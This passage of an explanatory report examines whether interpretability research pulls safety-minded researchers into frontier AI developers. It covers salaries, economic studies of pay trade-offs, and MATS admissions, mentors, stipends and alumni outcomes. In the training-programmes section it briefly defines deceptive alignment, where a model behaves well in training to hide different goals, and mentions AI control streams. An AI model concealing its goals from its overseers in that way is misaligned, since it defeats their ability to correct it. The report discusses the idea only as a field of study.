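How strongly these salaries attract people depends on their other options. A postdoctoral researcher would compare them with university pay, while an engineer with ten years' experience might compare them with pay at other technology companies. The adverts list the developers' salaries but not the alternatives their recruits turned down.

### What applicants and staff say drew them

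Ameisen briefly described his path into interpretability on the Latent Space podcast episode *The Utility of Interpretability*. Like many people, he had been following it as an interesting field with "fascinating, often beautiful papers". He was already at Anthropic, fine-tuning its production models, and his fascination grew until he changed teams. Interpretability drew him away from commercial model development and into research that the company describes as safety work, the opposite of the move critics fear.

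One applicant to Anthropic's fellowship for aspiring safety researchers published their application answers. They credited their first interest to Olah's 2020 work on a vision network, which they said had helped to dispel the "dark magic" inside such models. Olah did that work before Anthropic existed, so the applicant's account suggests that a well-known researcher can bring an audience to a new employer.

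The same applicant had spent four years as an engineer on machine-learning infrastructure and gave a 100 percent chance both of accepting a full-time offer from Anthropic and of staying interested in AI safety. But they didn't think the real challenge was preventing a hypothetical takeover by superintelligent AI, and they hoped interpretability would help language models run more efficiently. This is only one person, but the case complicates the worry about recruitment, because interpretability can bring a frontier developer recruits who were never likely to work on severe risks elsewhere.

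Other accounts come from people the company had already hired. Olah advertised jobs on social media in 2023 and told candidates that most of his team had come from other fields, including physics, biology and neuroscience. One recruit described switching from astronomy to interpretability about a year earlier. Another had paused a PhD to join the team full time and said the colleagues and the importance of the problems made it hard to imagine going back. Both were encouraging others to see the job as they did, and recruits who regretted the move had little reason to post, so these accounts are better evidence of what attracts people than of how often it attracts them.

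### The dispute over intent

The commenter who argued that young researchers choose interpretability for career capital also thought Anthropic and Google DeepMind seemed interested in sponsoring junior interpretability work because it fits their existing hiring process. In this commenter's view, the companies know how to judge such work and expect the people who do it to be more likely to move into capabilities work later. Another commenter in the same discussion suggested, more cynically, that safety spending in general is worthwhile for companies because it attracts talent and makes them look responsible to regulators.

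A third commenter doubted that managers at Google DeepMind think like this. The commenter was sceptical that a wish to hire for capabilities helped support Nanda's MATS stream, which they didn't think the company funded directly. They thought such thinking might bring the whole safety team some extra support, but considered it mostly a mistake from the company's point of view. They found the motive more plausible for Anthropic's junior hires and interns.

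The first commenter then conceded that Nanda seemed to have unusual freedom. They still believed Google DeepMind would be less happy for its staff to spend time mentoring if machine-learning researchers respected the results less, or if the work didn't show off engineering skill. The sceptic replied that ordinary staff there have a lot of freedom anyway.

By this point in the discussion, the claim had become much weaker. A manager may approve of mentoring because the projects look like good machine learning, without considering whether the students might one day build commercial models. If some did, the company would gain capabilities staff as a side effect. Nobody in the discussion produced a document showing what managers had planned.

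Anthropic intends to recruit people for interpretability. It wrote an article asking engineers to apply, and its advert for a research manager lists finding candidates and persuading them to accept among the duties. In the fellowship form that the applicant published, Anthropic asked how likely candidates were to accept a full-time job, so it was evidently thinking about future hires there too. It also asked how likely they were to stay interested in AI safety, which suggests it wanted more than engineering ability.

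It is much less clear whether Anthropic intends some of these recruits to move on to capabilities work, but its published material suggests that moving would be easy. The engineering article calls the borders between teams "porous in the best ways". In April 2024, Olah and a colleague announced a working group that would belong to both the interpretability and pretraining teams, and whose members would sometimes contribute to projects on both. A member could gradually become a pretraining engineer without anyone having planned it. The group was meant to find model designs that are easier to interpret, because some standard components make the analysis harder. Anthropic was still telling candidates about the project in January 2026.

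The evidence from Google DeepMind points the other way. Farquhar and Shah insist on recruits who worry about existential risk, which would make hiring harder if the company were looking for capabilities engineers. They also report that many former members of their team now work full time in safety, at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere. But they give no numbers, and a hiring post is unlikely to mention people who left safety work.

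Internal planning documents would be the best evidence of intent, because managers presumably have to give reasons when they ask for more interpretability staff or for time to mentor students. If those reasons included a supply of future capabilities engineers, the first commenter would be right. Interview forms would also help, since they might show whether interviewers score junior candidates on how well they would fit other teams.

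Records of transfers between teams could show whether interpretability recruits move into capabilities work more often than recruits from other safety teams, but not whether anyone intended them to. If the transfer rate were high but the planning documents didn't mention it, that would suggest the transfers were an unintended side effect.

Anthropic already collects some evidence of what attracts applicants. It asks people applying for interpretability engineering jobs why they want to work at the company, and tells them that great answers are often 200 to 400 words long. If applicants for jobs outside interpretability answer the same question, their answers could show how often interpretability research attracted them to the company.

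## What publishing and a social purpose are worth to job candidates

An applicant who tells Anthropic that interpretability attracted them might have applied anyway. Economists measure how much someone values a feature of a job more strictly, by how much pay they would give up to have it. A job with a feature that workers like can pay less than a similar job without it, and a job with a drawback, such as danger, has to pay more. Economists call this gap in pay a compensating differential.

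The studies below cover the freedom to publish, which many researchers care about, and an employer's social purpose, which frontier developers stress in their adverts. These are the nearest substitutes for interpretability, which none of the studies varied.

### Two offers to the same researcher

Suppose a researcher has two offers for similar work. One company would pay her $400,000 a year and let her publish her results. The other would pay $440,000 and keep them secret. She takes the first job if publishing is worth more than $40,000 a year to her, and the second if it is worth less.

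The extra pay one person would want before giving up publishing can differ from the pay gap that emerges across the labour market. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach call the first a "required wage premium" and the second a "compensating differential". If a company that bars publishing needs ten people and can find ten who don't care about publishing, it doesn't have to pay extra, however much everyone else would mind.

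Comparing salaries across companies can give a misleading estimate of how much pay researchers give up to publish, because companies that allow publishing may also hire stronger researchers. Suppose any researcher who takes a job that allows publishing earns $40,000 less. A strong researcher can earn $400,000 with publishing or $440,000 without it, and a weaker one can earn $300,000 or $340,000. If the strong researcher takes a job that allows publishing and the weaker one takes a job that doesn't, the publishing job appears to pay $60,000 more.

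The economist Scott Stern found a way round this problem in "Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?" (2004), a study that Sauermann and Roach build on. Many scientists receive several offers before they accept one, so Stern compared the offers that the same postdoctoral biologist had received. In simplified form, the pay that company j offers to researcher i is:

pay = aᵢ − d × sⱼ + other differences between the jobs

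Here aᵢ is the general level of pay the researcher can command, sⱼ is 1 if the company lets its scientists pursue and publish their own research and 0 if it doesn't, and d is the pay discount for that freedom. Subtracting one of a researcher's offers from another removes aᵢ, so differences in ability between researchers don't distort the estimate of d.

Stern found that job offers with more scientific freedom came with lower pay, even when he left out university jobs. The finding depended on comparing offers made to the same person.

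He also described how publishing could raise scientists' pay. A company may let its scientists publish because contact with other researchers gives it earlier access to discoveries it can sell, and it may share some of the proceeds with its scientists. Similarly, if interpretability research helps a company train better models, the company has a reason to pay more for it, even to people who would have done it for less.

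*How much does it cost to be a scientist?* (2016) found that academic scientists earned 28 percent less than industrial ones, or 13 percent less after accounting for personal characteristics and for which scientists choose each sector. The wage an academic could expect in industry rose with the time they spent on development and fell with the time they spent on research. The study wasn't about AI, but a university interpretability researcher who enjoys building tools might likewise gain more from moving to industry than a colleague who mainly wants to answer scientific questions.

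### What researchers would accept to stop publishing

Stern's method gives an average discount but doesn't show how much scientists differ from one another, so Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists directly. Each gave the lowest salary they would accept for research jobs that were identical except for the company's publishing rules. The difference between a person's answers is how much salary they would give up to be able to publish.

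The answers varied widely, and some scientists seemed to consider publishing a burden. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) reports a similar result from a larger survey of more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates. Over a third of those most likely to seek industrial research jobs said they would give up publishing for no extra pay, while some candidates would hardly give it up at any price. The questions were hypothetical, so candidates had nothing to lose by answering inaccurately.

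Candidates who rated their own ability highly, or who trained at top institutions, wanted more money to give up publishing. They also wanted more pay than other candidates when they could publish, so companies that allow publishing couldn't hire them for less. A secretive company can save money by hiring people who don't mind secrecy, but it may end up with weaker researchers. This gives frontier developers a commercial reason to let interpretability teams publish, apart from any benefit to safety.

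According to *The Price of Silence*, scientists who valued publications mainly for their help in the job market wanted less money to give them up than scientists who wanted to advance knowledge. Money presumably makes up for lost career prospects better than for a lost chance to contribute to science. Sauermann and Roach also point out that someone who accepts low pay now to build a publication record may demand higher pay later, or leave.

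The same distinction probably applies to students' motives for choosing interpretability. A student who took it up for career capital might switch to other work for a modest raise, while one who believes it could prevent a catastrophe would want far more or would refuse. The worry that recruits will drift into capabilities work therefore applies more to the first student, although their leaving would harm safety research less if they were never committed to it.

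Roach and Sauermann (2010) found in *A taste for science?* that PhD students who preferred industry had a weaker "taste for science" than those who preferred universities, cared more about salary and access to resources, and were more interested in work closer to a finished product. Some recruits who seem to join a frontier developer for its interpretability research may really be joining for its computing power, and would have gone there to study something else.

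### Charity and the price of a one-minute job

In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) tested whether people would give up real money for a social purpose, which surveys can't show. She ran two experiments on people who thought they were only applying for work.

In the first, she posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments, and offered a one-minute job interpreting an image. While applicants waited to hear whether they qualified, some saw only a notice asking them to wait, and others also read about the company's donations to charity. Each applicant marked which payments between 0 and 30 cents they would accept. Burbano selected a payment at random, and only people who had agreed to that amount could do the job. An applicant who exaggerated their price could lose the job but couldn't raise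 the pay, so it made sense to answer honestly.

The 92 people in the control group wanted 15.8 cents on average, and the 342 who read about the donations wanted 14.0 cents. This 11 percent difference was significant at the 10 percent level but not at the usual 5 percent level.

The effect was much clearer among workers with perfect ratings from previous employers, while the rest barely responded. In the control group, the top-rated workers wanted about 7 cents more than the others, after adjustment for characteristics such as age and education. Among workers who had read about the donations, this premium was under 1 cent.

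The second experiment used larger jobs and a real employer. A start-up advertised data entry on Elance, a website where freelancers bid for work, and told half the applicants that it wanted to benefit the community and the environment. Those applicants bid $73 on average, 44 percent less than the control group's $131.

That figure is probably too high. Only 79 people bid, and a few very large bids raised the control group's average. When Burbano excluded extreme bids and adjusted for the bidders' characteristics, the difference fell to about $30. The people who read the message were also more likely than the control group to live in Asia and less likely to live in the United States, but the difference was still $49 after adjusting for location. The message also mentioned excellent service to customers, so she couldn't attribute the whole effect to social purpose.

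In her first experiment, workers who took the donations as a sign that the employer would treat them well asked for less money. Feeling good about working for the company had no clear link to the pay they asked for once she accounted for their other impressions. This suggests an explanation that has little to do with altruism. The findings are only correlations, but they make sense on a website where workers can't be sure that a stranger will pay them.

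Candidates at an established company have less reason to worry about being cheated out of their salary, but safety-motivated researchers may still wonder whether the company will keep its safety promises when doing so becomes expensive. A long record of interpretability papers could reassure them, since it costs a company much more than a paragraph about its values. If so, interpretability might also attract people who don't want to work on it, such as an engineer who sees the papers as evidence that the company is serious about safety. Burbano didn't test this, but the results make it plausible.

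Her experiments mostly concern the pay people ask for after they have found a job. Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) studied who applies, and found in a large field experiment that socially oriented work attracted more applicants, and more productive ones. For a frontier developer, this may matter more than paying lower salaries, because one excellent researcher can be worth more than the savings on several salaries.

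A social purpose can also make people work less. In another field experiment, with more than 1,500 workers, the number who shirked their main duties rose by 24 percent when the employer introduced a social responsibility programme. This fitted "moral licensing", in which people who feel they have done some good allow themselves to behave worse elsewhere. An AI researcher could feel that working for a safety-minded company is enough of a contribution, and pay less attention to what their own project does.

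### Why a shared mission benefits the employer

Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak, economists whose 2005 work Burbano cites, modelled workers who care about their employer's mission. A simplified version of their model shows how both sides can gain. A project is worth π to the employer if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The worker chooses an effort level e, which equals the probability of success and lowers the worker's payoff by e²/2. The employer pays a bonus b for success and nothing for failure. A worker who shares the mission also gets a personal benefit θ from success, in addition to the bonus.

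The worker maximises e(b + θ) − e²/2 by choosing e = b + θ. The employer keeps π − b from each success, so its expected profit is (b + θ)(π − b), which is highest when b = (π − θ)/2.

Suppose success is worth $800,000 to the employer, so that π = 0.8 with everything measured in millions of dollars. If the worker doesn't care about the mission, the best bonus is $400,000, the project has a 40 percent chance of success, and the employer expects a profit of $160,000. If the worker values success at $200,000, the best bonus falls to $300,000, but the chance of success rises to 50 percent and the expected profit to $250,000. The worker is also better off, because the personal benefit outweighs the smaller bonus and the extra effort.

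The gain depends on a match between the worker and the employer. A researcher who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe gets no personal benefit from a project she thinks is unrelated to that goal. A company can attract people with a high θ by describing interpretability as a foundation for safety. In the model, θ is genuine, but a researcher may later decide that the company oversold the mission.

Competition raises pay without removing the employer's advantage. Suppose rival offers would leave the researcher $180,000 better off after accounting for her effort. An employer whose mission she doesn't share has to offer a $600,000 bonus to win her, and expects a $120,000 profit. An employer whose mission she values at $200,000 can win her with a $400,000 bonus and expects a $240,000 profit. Competition has raised the second employer's bonus to what a worker indifferent to the mission would get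 without competition.

### When every offer is high

High pay at frontier developers is consistent with a strong attraction to interpretability, because a well-paid recruit may still have turned down a higher offer. A moderate preference will mostly affect choices between similar offers. Suppose a researcher would give up $30,000 a year to work on interpretability. If one frontier developer offers her $480,000 for interpretability and another offers $500,000 for something else, she will take the first offer. Her preference would hardly affect a choice between either company and a non-profit offering $150,000. Interpretability could then help Anthropic hire someone who would otherwise have joined OpenAI, without bringing anyone new into frontier developers.

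A counterargument is that money matters less to people who already have a lot of it. A researcher who earns $500,000 may give up $100,000 for better work more readily than a postdoctoral researcher would give up $10,000. The surveys of PhD candidates and the experiments on freelancers offer little guidance here because they involved much lower pay.

A survey using the method in *The Price of Silence* could fill the gap by asking AI researchers for the lowest salary they would accept for interpretability, other safety work and capabilities work at the same company, and then at a non-profit. The first set of answers would show how much pay researchers would give up to work on the subject they prefer, and the second would show whether that amount is large enough to move anyone between the two kinds of employer. Data on how long staff stay at each company can't separate these preferences from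 loyalty to colleagues or from shares that an employee would lose by leaving.

Burbano distinguishes between purpose in the work itself and purpose in the employer. An interpretability researcher at a frontier developer may have both, but a transfer to capabilities work leaves only the employer's purpose. Someone who joined for the company's mission might accept the transfer at the same salary, while someone who joined for the research would want a raise or start looking for another job.

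## How training programmes lead interpretability students towards companies

Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, said in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that candidates need strong technical skills, finished research with their name on it, and references from people whom employers trust. A few good weekend projects therefore won't get a newcomer one of the jobs the companies advertise. Hiring managers tell Kidd that they have the money and the need, but find it extremely hard to hire people who are good enough.

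Training programmes prepare newcomers for interpretability work in stages. A student might take an introductory course, learn research engineering at ARENA, join a mentored fellowship such as MATS, and then join a company's own fellowship or go straight into a job, though many people skip steps. Companies are more involved in the later stages. Some of the MATS mentors who choose fellows work for frontier developers, and companies choose the fellows for their own programmes.

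### Introductory courses and ARENA

Kidd encourages everyone to start with a basic course in AI safety, such as the one from the non-profit BlueDot Impact. MATS grew out of an early version of that course. The MATS pilot, which began in December 2021, had no open applications and took people the course had nominated. Kidd was one of about five who went on to do research.

Two years later anyone could apply, but MATS still wanted applicants to know the basics. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, describes the ideal candidate as someone who knows as much as a graduate of the course, has done postgraduate-level research and wants a career reducing catastrophic risk from AI. Some mentors accepted engineering experience instead of research.

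Knowledge of AI safety seems to matter less for interpretability than for some other subjects. For example, Kidd said that an applicant who doesn't understand deceptive alignment, the idea that a model might behave well in training to hide different goals, could be in trouble with a mentor who works on AI control. He said this probably matters less for an interpretability stream, unless the project is about deception. A technically strong student can therefore get quite far in interpretability without having thought much about the dangers the research is meant to address.

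ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is more practical and trains people in the machine-learning engineering that safety research needs. Nanda includes its tutorials in the reading he gives his applicants. In ARENA's June 2023 cohort, 14 of the 16 final projects were on interpretability, the pattern that worried Segerie. An organiser replied that the projects were meant to teach engineering.

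That is a fair reply, because students, like hackathon teams, may pick interpretability for a short exercise without planning to specialise. The count is also three years old and covers a single cohort. But a student's choice of project can still affect what they do next. A student who leaves ARENA with an interpretability project has work to show an interpretability mentor, and MATS has since used a scoring formula that rewards this kind of match.

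### How MATS chooses mentors and fellows

MATS calls its selection process a "chain of trust". Its staff choose advisers, the advisers rate people who want to be mentors, the mentors choose fellows, and the fellows often choose their own projects. For winter 2024-25, the 12 advisers, who came from non-profits, companies' safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmakers, scored prospective mentors out of ten. MATS generally accepted those who averaged at least seven, and chose some of those between five and seven to keep the research varied.

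Admission to MATS used to depend almost entirely on individual mentors. For summer 2026, MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of its admissions data. A language model screened out those of the roughly 2,200 applicants who clearly fell short and scored the rest against written criteria. About 600 reached the final stage, where mentors ranked the applicants to their own streams, and MATS made about 120 offers.

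A companion analysis, *Where do MATS alumni go?*, gives the formula for applicants to empirical research:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS then adjusted the research part of the score for relevance. It counted in full if the applicant's experience directly matched the streams they had applied to, but was multiplied by 0.85 if the experience was in an adjacent area and by 0.60 if it was in a distant one. For example, an applicant to an interpretability stream who earned eight out of ten on everything before the adjustment would score 8.0 if they had done interpretability research, but 6.4 if they had only done research in a distant field.

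The adjustment makes sense for a mentor who has ten or twelve weeks to help a student produce a paper, but it also makes early choices harder to reverse. A student who picked interpretability at ARENA because it suited a short project would score better for interpretability streams than for streams in an unrelated field. The effect is probably modest, because the score worked mainly as a minimum standard. Mentors almost never ranked applicants whose scores were in the bottom tenths of the final stage, but above that level the score predicted their choices much less well.

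Mentors in interpretability streams put a lot of weight on mathematics and research skills, while those in control and oversight streams valued software engineering and soft skills. The emphasis on mathematics is a little surprising, since Nanda tells newcomers they need less advanced mathematics than they think. But the comparison left out his stream, and other mentors may treat mathematical training as a sign of general ability.

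Tests of programming skill have probably influenced admissions more than they should. In winter 2023-24, 40 percent of admitted fellows had perfect scores on a commercial coding test, compared with 15 percent of applicants. *MATS fellow selection* found the same tendency in three later cohorts. A randomly chosen successful applicant had a higher coding score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70 to 78 percent of the time. Yet among admitted fellows, the score was almost unrelated to how highly mentors rated their work.

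Some of this is expected, because a test can't distinguish well between people who nearly all did well on it. But it supports the suspicion that so many interpretability researchers are capable engineers because of selection rather than the subject's appeal. The analysis recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it.

### Who pays for the training

Philanthropic donors fund MATS. The supporters it thanked for 2024 include Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which all make grants for AI safety. None of the supporters is a frontier developer. Some of the world's best-funded companies therefore hire people who were trained with charitable money.

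For its 12-week programme in summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 of computing power, housing, meals and travel. About three quarters of fellows stay on for a funded extension of six to twelve months, which gives them time to finish a paper and look for a job.

Many fellows would have accepted a much smaller stipend. Rocket and colleagues describe a survey that asked alumni for the lowest amount they would have accepted, almost the same question that Sauermann and Roach had asked life scientists. The average answer was $2,160 a month, and 35 percent of respondents said they would have taken part for nothing. MATS lowered the stipend from $40 an hour to $30, which paid for about 18 more fellows.

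MATS pointed out two weaknesses in these answers. Alumni already knew how useful the programme had been to them, while applicants have to guess. And anyone who found the stipend too low never became an alumnus, so the survey didn't include them. The surveys of where alumni work have the same problem.

### Interpretability's share at MATS

In winter 2023-24, 52 percent of the fellows' final presentations involved interpretability, and 37 percent involved mechanistic interpretability in particular. Talks on the subject filled the whole first day of a two-day symposium. Rocket and colleagues thought mechanistic interpretability was over-represented. They planned to reduce its share when choosing the next mentors and to increase the share of evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do), oversight and control.

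MATS had carried out this plan by the following winter. Of the 87 people who applied to be mentors for winter 2024-25, 24 worked on interpretability, more than on any other subject. MATS accepted seven of them, or 29 percent, compared with about half of the other applicants. Six of the 12 advisers, including Nanda, worked on some kind of interpretability themselves. MATS has since described the change as deliberate.

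| Cohort | What was counted | Interpretability's share |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023-24 | Final presentations | 52% |
| Winter 2023-24 | Fellows | 44% |
| Winter 2024-25 | People applying to be mentors | 28% |
| Winter 2024-25 | Accepted mentors | 18% |
| Winter 2024-25 | Fellows | 23% |
| Winter 2026 | Probably mentors | 26% |

The share of fellows in interpretability roughly halved in a year, from about 28 of 63 to 18 of 77. It fell less than the share of mentors did because interpretability mentors took more fellows each, an average of 2.6 compared with 1.9 in other fields.

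The figure for winter 2026 comes from Kidd, who told The Cognitive Revolution that the programme was "something like" 27 percent evaluations and 26 percent interpretability. His interviewer had asked about mentors. If Kidd's percentages refer to mentors, interpretability had regained some ground since the previous winter, though it was still far from its earlier dominance. MATS had 87 fellows in that cohort, and 26 percent of them would be about 23 people.

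The information on other recent cohorts is less clear. MATS's *Summer 2025* gives totals of 98 fellows and 57 mentors but doesn't divide them by subject. MATS has since reorganised its tracks by type of work, so interpretability no longer has its own track. Most interpretability work now falls under empirical research, along with control and evaluations.

How many newcomers train in interpretability depends on more than their enthusiasm. MATS halved the share of its students working on interpretability in one year, largely by accepting different mentors, even though interpretability remained the most popular subject among people who wanted to mentor. Some students who missed out may have studied it elsewhere, but those who joined MATS to work on something else gained experience, references and contacts in another field.

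### Getting into Neel Nanda's stream

Nanda runs his own admissions process alongside the one for the rest of MATS. In August 2025 he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and send him a write-up. Two years earlier the suggested time was about ten hours.

He hopes to learn something new from an application. In a good one, the applicant states a hypothesis about a model, gathers evidence for and against it, and explains the result clearly. Someone who started from his exercise on cheerful text, for example, would need to do more than show that adding a vector makes GPT-2 Small sound happier. They might investigate why the model sometimes produces gibberish instead, and check whether their explanation predicts when it will.

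Nanda strongly recommends that applicants use AI tools for the task, because he wants to see how well they would do research in practice. But he rejects write-ups that read like careless machine output. MATS is stricter about its general application and may disqualify people who use a language model to write any part of it, unless a particular test allows this.

About 32 people then enter a five-week paid online phase. For the first three weeks, they read papers and do small projects together part-time. For the last two, they work full-time in pairs on a research sprint. Nanda chooses about eight of them, largely on the results of the sprint, for 12 weeks of research in Berkeley. Each pair there works on a paper and meets him for an hour and a half a week.

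MATS as a whole has become much harder to get into. It accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022 and 15 percent in winter 2023-24, when individual mentors' rates ranged from 2.6 to 33 percent. In summer 2025 it accepted 4.3 percent of the people who started an application, or about 7 percent of those who completed every stage. The roughly 120 offers for summer 2026 amount to about 5.5 percent of applicants.

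In his last cut, Nanda chooses eight of the 32 people who have passed his research task. His overall acceptance rate depends on how many people attempt the task. It would match the MATS average for summer 2026 if about 145 did, and would be lower if more did.

Nanda designed the task to find promising people who lack credentials, and it seems to work. Five of his eight fellows in summer 2025 had little previous experience of interpretability. He has also taken people who had already written several good papers on it, including Arthur Conmy and Joshua Engels.

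The task also selects for people who enjoy this kind of work. Nanda warns people that if it doesn't sound fun, they probably shouldn't apply. Those who get through have shown that they can make progress on an interpretability problem in a couple of days. Most of them probably enjoyed it, so Segerie would find them hard to redirect.

Some unsuccessful applicants have told Nanda that they enjoyed the task so much that it convinced them to pursue a research career. In summer 2025, five people who did not get past his online phase found other MATS mentors through it, and he helped eight to ten of those who were not selected write papers based on their sprints.

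The main reward for those who succeed is a paper. At the end of the winter 2023-24 programme, over 60 percent of all MATS fellows named their publication record as an obstacle to a successful career, more than named any other obstacle. Nanda's recent fellows have all published work from the programme at a leading machine-learning conference, as joint first authors. They leave with finished research and a senior researcher who can vouch for them, which is much of what Kidd says employers want.

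That senior researcher also works for Google DeepMind. Conmy was one of Nanda's fellows and now leads an applied interpretability team under him at the company. He now has a MATS stream as well, and plans to interview people from Nanda's sprint whom Nanda doesn't have room for. Donors pay for the students' training, while company staff decide who gets it and learn a great deal about possible future colleagues.

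### Streams and fellowships run by companies

Anthropic's researchers are involved in MATS on a larger scale. Students use a single application to apply to a large group of mentors in the "megastream", which MATS also calls the "Anthropic Stream". The stream covers control, oversight, model welfare and several other subjects, as well as research on models' internals.

Mentorship begins with an Anthropic-run session in which dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations propose projects. Fellows have about a week to try some of them before submitting their preferences. The person who proposed a project usually becomes its main mentor. Many fellows receive funding and mentorship to finish their work after the programme. MATS tells applicants that fellows often find long-term jobs in safety research at places such as Anthropic, Redwood and OpenAI.

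Anthropic's own fellowship brings potential recruits even closer to the company. Anthropic selects and funds the fellows itself, and it asks applicants about full-time offers, which shows that it has later hiring in mind. A MATS mentor might recommend a good student to several employers, but a company that runs its own fellowship has an interest in keeping the best people.

Both arrangements let an employer watch somebody work before deciding whether to hire them. Kidd argued in the comments on the winter 2023-24 report that MATS lets senior researchers observe a fellow's competence and values for up to six and a half months. He thinks companies' safety teams should be larger and made up of experienced people who care about the risks, and that MATS helps with both.

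Evidence that a recruit can work independently matters more as teams grow. Kidd said in January 2026 that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year and that one person there had 18 people reporting to them. A manager in that position has little time to train a beginner and needs recruits who can soon lead research themselves. A fellowship shows whether someone can do this much better than an interview does.

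### Why so many fellows want company jobs

Twenty-three fellows told MATS which organisations they would most like to see at a careers fair in winter 2023-24. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI came top. A commenter who works on AI policy found this striking, and suspected that most fellows could do more good at government institutes, at independent evaluators or in new organisations.

Kidd's main explanation was the research fellows were already doing. Forty-four percent of fellows worked on interpretability and another 17 percent on oversight or control, and companies had world-leading teams in these areas. Nanda agreed, though he admitted he was biased as a Google DeepMind employee. He thought Anthropic's team was clearly a fantastic option for an interpretability researcher, and outside the three companies he could mainly suggest Apollo Research and various academic groups.

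The policy commenter replied that causation probably ran in both directions, since some people choose a subject because companies work on it. They added that MATS selects mentors and fellows, so it has a lot of influence over what fellows want. They contrasted MATS with the ERA fellowship, where two thirds of fellows would be working on AI governance or its technical side. Kidd answered that MATS had approached 25 governance researchers about mentoring and that there weren't enough available.

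Kidd and the commenter could both be right. A student who has spent three months on interpretability will naturally want to meet employers who do it, and most of the largest teams are at companies. But that student might have worked on something else if MATS had offered different mentors. The survey is weak evidence because it covered only 23 of the 63 fellows and asked whom they wanted to meet, not whose offer they would accept.

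The later cut in interpretability's share could help to show why fellows were drawn to companies. If the subject drew them, their interest in company jobs should have weakened as more of them worked on other things. If they mostly wanted the pay and prestige, it should have stayed the same. MATS could test this by comparing the lists from its careers fairs, although companies also hire for oversight and control, which would make the result harder to interpret.

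Nanda also argued that some alignment research needs direct access to frontier models. This is a weaker reason for interpretability researchers to join a company than it is for others. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that fellows and independent groups keep producing excellent interpretability papers with open models, which are now about as capable as the frontier models of a short time ago. He thought research on overseeing very capable systems depended more on having the newest models. Many interpretability fellows may be drawn to company jobs more by the colleagues, engineering support and salary than by research they couldn't do elsewhere.

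### How committed the fellows are

Kidd accepted that some fellows might be partly motivated by money or status. To show that most were not, he cited mentors' ratings of how strongly each fellow was motivated to reduce AI risk. The median rating was eight out of ten, and 85 percent of fellows scored at least six. A score of five meant the fellow might change focus entirely if the work became too inconvenient.

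Another commenter objected that many of those mentors worked at frontier developers, so they had already made the choice the critics worried about. Kidd then divided the ratings by the mentor's employer. Of the fellows who scored five or lower, 63 percent had a mentor at a frontier developer, compared with 27 percent of those who scored six or higher.

He suggested that company mentors might be stricter judges or might have less committed fellows, and thought both were probably true. The commenter thought the second explanation much more likely. The ratings can't separate the two, because each mentor judged only their own fellows. The numbers are also small. If the ratings cover the 56 fellows whom mentors evaluated that winter, the 63 percent is probably five people out of eight.

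The ratings suggest that commitment varies within a single cohort, and that less committed fellows more often have company mentors. The balance may have shifted further towards less committed fellows since. In a more recent exchange about admissions, a MATS representative agreed with a critic that a growing number of mentors care mainly about whether a fellow can do research, usually in machine learning, and not about their grasp of AI safety strategy. The representative considered this an advantage. The critic blamed it on the companies, which have the most money to hire machine-learning researchers and attract the most applicants.

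MATS also asked fellows what they would have done that winter without the programme. The most common answer, at 24 percent, was independent alignment research without a mentor. Another 21 percent would have been working at a technology company outside alignment, and 13 percent would have been taking classes. One fellow said they would probably have looked for a research engineer job at an AI developer, but that this might not have been realistic.

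The fellows were thus a mixture of people already trying to do safety research and people MATS drew away from ordinary technical work. If someone from the second group ends up at Anthropic, the company may have gained a recruit from the software industry rather than from a safety non-profit. But the question was only about one winter, and fellows might have answered differently about the next five years.

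### Where alumni go

In 2024 Kidd said that only 3.7 percent of surveyed MATS alumni were working on capabilities. One alumnus had joined a capabilities team at a frontier developer and transferred to safety projects as soon as they could.

MATS got a similar result when it surveyed alumni later that year and received 72 replies, a response rate of 46 percent. Of those who replied, 49 percent were working or interning on alignment or control. Three people chose "capabilities" to describe their work, and two of them described pretraining work at Anthropic. Critics of the recruiting route fear this outcome, but it involves only two people, and the result doesn't show whether either had studied interpretability.

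The larger problem is the people who didn't reply. The response rate was 46 percent, so MATS had asked about 157 alumni and about 85 didn't answer. If none of the 85 worked on capabilities, the true share would be about 2 percent, and if all of them did, it would be 56 percent. Neither extreme is believable, but if the people who didn't answer were three times as likely as those who did to work on capabilities, the overall share would be about 9 percent, more than twice what the survey found.

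There are good reasons to expect a difference in that direction. Someone who has left safety research may ignore messages from a safety programme, or may not want to tell it what they do now. People who replied also chose their own labels. An engineer who trains commercial models to follow instructions more reliably could honestly call the job either alignment or capabilities.

A newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. MATS counted 446 fellows in total soon afterwards, so the response rate was about 28 percent if it invited nearly all of them. *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that the respondents were mostly engaged and successful alumni, and treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact. It doesn't define its employer categories clearly enough to show how many alumni work at frontier developers.

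The survey is more useful on how alumni think MATS helped them. The most common answer was better research or technical skills (32 people). Alumni also mentioned a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). A stronger CV, connections and a reference would help somebody get almost any job in machine learning, inside or outside AI safety.

MATS presents a much more positive picture to applicants. According to one advert for summer 2026, about 80 percent of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. Another version gives the 80 percent figure only for those who graduated before 2025, which leaves out the newest alumni, many of whom would still have been on extensions or looking for work. According to both versions, about 10 percent have co-founded AI safety start-ups.

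The 80 percent is compatible with the 49 percent from 2024 because "AI safety or security" covers much more than jobs and internships in alignment or control. This broader category counts safety researchers at OpenAI together with those at universities and small non-profits, so the 80 percent doesn't measure how many alumni have gone to frontier developers.

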